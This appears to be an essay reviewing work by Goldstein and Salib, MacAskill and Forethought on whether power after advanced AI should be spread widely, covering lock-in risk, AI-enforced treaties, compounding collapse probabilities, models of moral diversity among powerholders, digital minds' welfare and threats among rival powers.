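Goldstein and Salib doubt that early owners keep such advantages. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie once dominated American oil and steel, but their companies' successors don't dominate the world markets today. Owners trade, competitors invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies. This argument is persuasive for companies. But while the US government could break up Standard Oil in 1911, a country with most of the solar system's energy would have no government above it and could also refuse to sell.

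### Everybody signs

The powers could instead agree on a settlement that none of them can undo. Each would build its military AI to obey a treaty and let the others inspect that AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers neutral "treaty bots" that would enforce a deal, and notes that the deal could stay in force after both sides regretted it. The parties might have good reasons for such a deal, such as preventing a war or banning a weapon that one person could use to kill a billion people.

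Goldstein and Salib don't see why anybody would want such a permanent deal, since contracts, laws and elections already let people bind themselves for shorter periods. One reason might be fear of becoming weaker. For example, a country that expects its rival to overtake it in fifty years would want a promise that outlasts its own ability to enforce it.

The American constitution contains promises with and without an end date. It prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and nobody could amend that clause until then. A ban took effect on the first possible day. The constitution also guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate unless the state agrees to give it up, and this promise has no end date. California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators. An AI-enforced treaty would be much less dangerous with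 an end date than without one.

### Nobody chooses

Competition could also lock in an outcome that none of the powers wanted. If ignoring safety or the welfare of digital minds makes an economy grow faster, the least scrupulous countries will gain ground, and the others may lower their standards to keep up. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI because their rivals have, and people could end up with too little influence to take those decisions back.

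Goldstein and Salib expect democracies to resist this. If AI took most people's jobs, most voters would want redistribution, and the money they received would let them keep influencing the economy as customers. A government that taxed privately owned AI would also still need the owners' cooperation, whereas a Gulf monarchy that owns its oil needs very little from its citizens.

This is a fair reply as long as votes still count. It is less convincing if the government has robots that are loyal to it and can seize privately owned ones. Goldstein and Salib even argue that if one private company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily expropriate it. That is hard to believe if the company's AI also runs the police and the army.

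### How small risks add up

If the spread of power has the same chance $p$ of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting $t$ years is $(1-p)^t$:

| Yearly risk | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the risk of collapse tenfold makes dispersed power last about ten times as long, but any constant risk eventually leads to collapse. Dispersed power has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the chance of never collapsing is about 82%. If it instead falls to half its initial level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on, dispersed power has about a 60% chance of lasting ten thousand years. It will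 still collapse eventually, because the sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$ grows without limit.

MacAskill describes how a government might become more secure over time, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure itself for another forty. Seventeen such steps would cover more than a million years. If each step had a 5% chance of failing, the government would have about a 42% chance of completing all seventeen. If the chance of failing started at 5% and halved with each step, it would have about a 90% chance.

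People who wanted to keep power spread out could use the same method. They could learn from near misses, add more independent safeguards, and settle places too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. They would be safer still if invention stopped and permanently loyal AI systems enforced the rules. But MacAskill lists those last two measures among the things that could lock in the future.

Collapse would matter less if people could recover from it, as they often have before. If power had a 1% chance of becoming concentrated each year, and a 5% chance each year of spreading out again once concentrated, it would be spread out five-sixths of the time in the long run. Lock-in is so dangerous because it could reduce the chance of spreading out again to zero.

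*AGI and Lock-in* argues that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering some permanent state, it will eventually enter one. The only way to avoid this is to make all such states extremely unlikely forever, which is already a kind of lock-in. A world therefore can't stay open to everything. The paper suggests an institution that resists all change except what comes about through processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

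### Whether democracy could become a trap

Some critics worry that such an institution would lock in liberal democracy. Democracy may be the best system people have tried so far, but an AI that protects it under all circumstances would prevent people from adopting a better one discovered later. People also couldn't fix a designer's mistake if the AI refused all changes to itself.

Goldstein and Salib reply that democracy includes ways of changing itself, from ordinary laws to constitutional amendments. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best.

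That works for mistakes that hurt voters. It may not work if the voters live for thousands of years and have designed their children to agree with them, because they could keep every democratic procedure and never use it to change anything important. Goldstein and Salib think people who avoid uncomfortable arguments tend to lose out to people who don't, because isolation puts them at a disadvantage. But that disadvantage would be much smaller for someone with a well-defended star system and machines that could make whatever they needed than it was for a hermit in the desert.

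### Whether more powerholders would mean better values

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, from 2026, asks how many people should hold power for the future to go almost as well as possible. Its main model divides powerholders into three types:

- *Bodhisattvas* want to fill as much of the universe as they can with diverse, flourishing beings. The model treats them as having the correct values.
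- *Rivals* want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- *Easygoers*, who are by far the most common, mostly want a good life nearby and don't care much about distant galaxies.

In the model, the universe is auctioned off after AI has transformed the economy. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way, but distant galaxies stay cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those. Nearly all resources are far away, so the model measures the value of the future by the bodhisattvas' share, $B/(B+R)$, where $B$ and $R$ are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

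If each of $N$ powerholders has a chance $p$ of being a bodhisattva and $q$ of being a rival, the expected value is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}\left(1-(1-p-q)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder wants the distant galaxies, and the fraction is the share that bodhisattvas can then expect. The model also has a version with *destroyers*, any one of whom would reduce the value to zero. With one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people, the results are:

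| Powerholders | Value with no destroyers | Value if one person in a million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 50% | almost 0 |

At first, adding powerholders helps because the group is more likely to include a bodhisattva. Once the group has several, adding more people increases bodhisattvas and rivals in the same proportion, so the value levels off. It levels off much lower if rivals are more common. With one rival in every hundred people, the bodhisattvas could expect only about 1%.

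Nobody knows how rare bodhisattvas are. Forethought's estimates range from one person in four to one in a million, based on multiplying rough guesses about how many people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, would reflect in the right way, and start from the right intuitions. Averaged over that range, the value keeps rising with the number of powerholders until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million. Accounting for destroyers lowers the best number to about 10,000, though Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage.

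A separate model covers people who all want the distant galaxies for themselves. Suppose each of them values a unit of spending on some shared ideal a thousandth as much as a unit spent on their own project. None of them would fund the ideal on their own. But if a thousand people all agree to give one unit each, everyone gets back as much value as they gave up, and with more than a thousand people they all gain. Having more powerholders therefore makes it possible to fund ideals that everyone cares about only slightly, provided that everyone can make a binding deal.

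Powerholders might also improve each other's values by arguing. Forethought expects the first ten to a hundred powerholders to provide most of the benefit of having equals who disagree. It expects adding more, up to about 10,000, to help further by including people with rare but important moral ideas. Overall, it estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, but suspects the true figure is higher because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it.

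This is a much stronger reason to prevent a coup by ten people than to give power to eight billion people instead of a million. Even the case against small groups depends on who is in them. In the model, powerholders differ from each other as much as people picked at random, but 10,000 members of one ruling party might add little more variety than a few dozen strangers.

The model also assumes that a galaxy twice as large is twice as valuable, so good lives near Earth count for almost nothing. Someone who thinks a rich and free Milky Way would be most of what matters should care less about finding a bodhisattva. And the auction has to be peaceful, which requires some of the common rules that wide distribution is meant to secure.

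Goldstein and Salib doubt that a good future depends so much on good people, because markets can benefit everyone even when participants are selfish. They measure welfare mainly by whether people get what they want, and concede that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consists of particular goods such as friendship or pleasure. Their approach also has trouble accounting for beings who want something but have neither money nor votes.

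### Those outside the balance

Factory farms raise and kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. Breeders have made these birds grow about four times as fast as chickens did in the 1950s. Power could be perfectly equal among humans without changing this, because proposals to spread technology widely don't give any power to chickens.

Digital minds could be in the same position. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems can be conscious, but if some can, whoever owns the computers they run on could copy them, alter them or make them suffer. Spreading computers that could run such minds would reduce people's power over each other while giving billions of people complete power over the minds they owned. An owner could also design a mind to say that it enjoyed serving, which would make abuse hard to detect.

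If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AI systems that only obey their owners, capping AI systems' total share of votes, or limiting how fast they can reproduce. A cap on votes would protect humans, but if most conscious beings were digital, it would also leave the majority permanently outvoted.

People with power sometimes protect those without it. For example, the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. Under Forethought's model of shared ideals, this could happen on a larger scale, because many people care slightly about animals and might agree to pay for their protection if others did too. But the agreement would bind only those who joined it, and one person outside it with a large data centre could create more suffering than all its members prevented.

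A single ruler wouldn't necessarily treat digital minds better than many owners would. Suppose one person in 10,000 would torment digital minds if nobody stopped them. A ruler picked at random would have a 0.01% chance of being one of them and would control every computer. Among eight billion equal owners, about 800,000 would be tormentors, and they would control 0.01% of the computers. The expected amount of torment is the same, but a single ruler brings a small chance of torment on an enormous scale, while equal ownership makes torment on a smaller scale certain. MacAskill thinks the people likely to become dictators are more sadistic than average, which counts in favour of spreading power. So does the chance that other owners would step in.

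### Threats among many powers

Conflict could cause suffering that even the people responsible didn't want. A group might threaten to release a plague, or to create and torture digital minds, unless others met its demands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such threats favour callous groups, because a group that cares about many lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them. If the threats work, power will gradually move to the people most willing to make them.

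The natural defence against threats is to promise never to give in, so that nobody gains by making them. Advanced AI might make such a promise believable, but it might equally let the other side bind itself to carry out its threat. If both sides commit themselves before learning what the other has done, the threat is carried out even though neither side benefits. Suppose there are a thousand groups, each with a 1% chance of making a terrible threat in a given year, and one threat in a hundred ends this way. There would then be about one such disaster every ten years.

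With more groups, more threats are possible, although each group may have less to threaten with. Some researchers are looking for agreements that would make a failed threat less harmful without making threats more profitable. The powers could also inspect each other's computers for deliberate cruelty. Forethought similarly suggests that the others could demand verifiable promises from a destroyer before letting it leave the solar system. Checking afterward would be slow because the nearest star is more than four light years away, so inspectors on Earth would learn about anything that happened there at least four years late.
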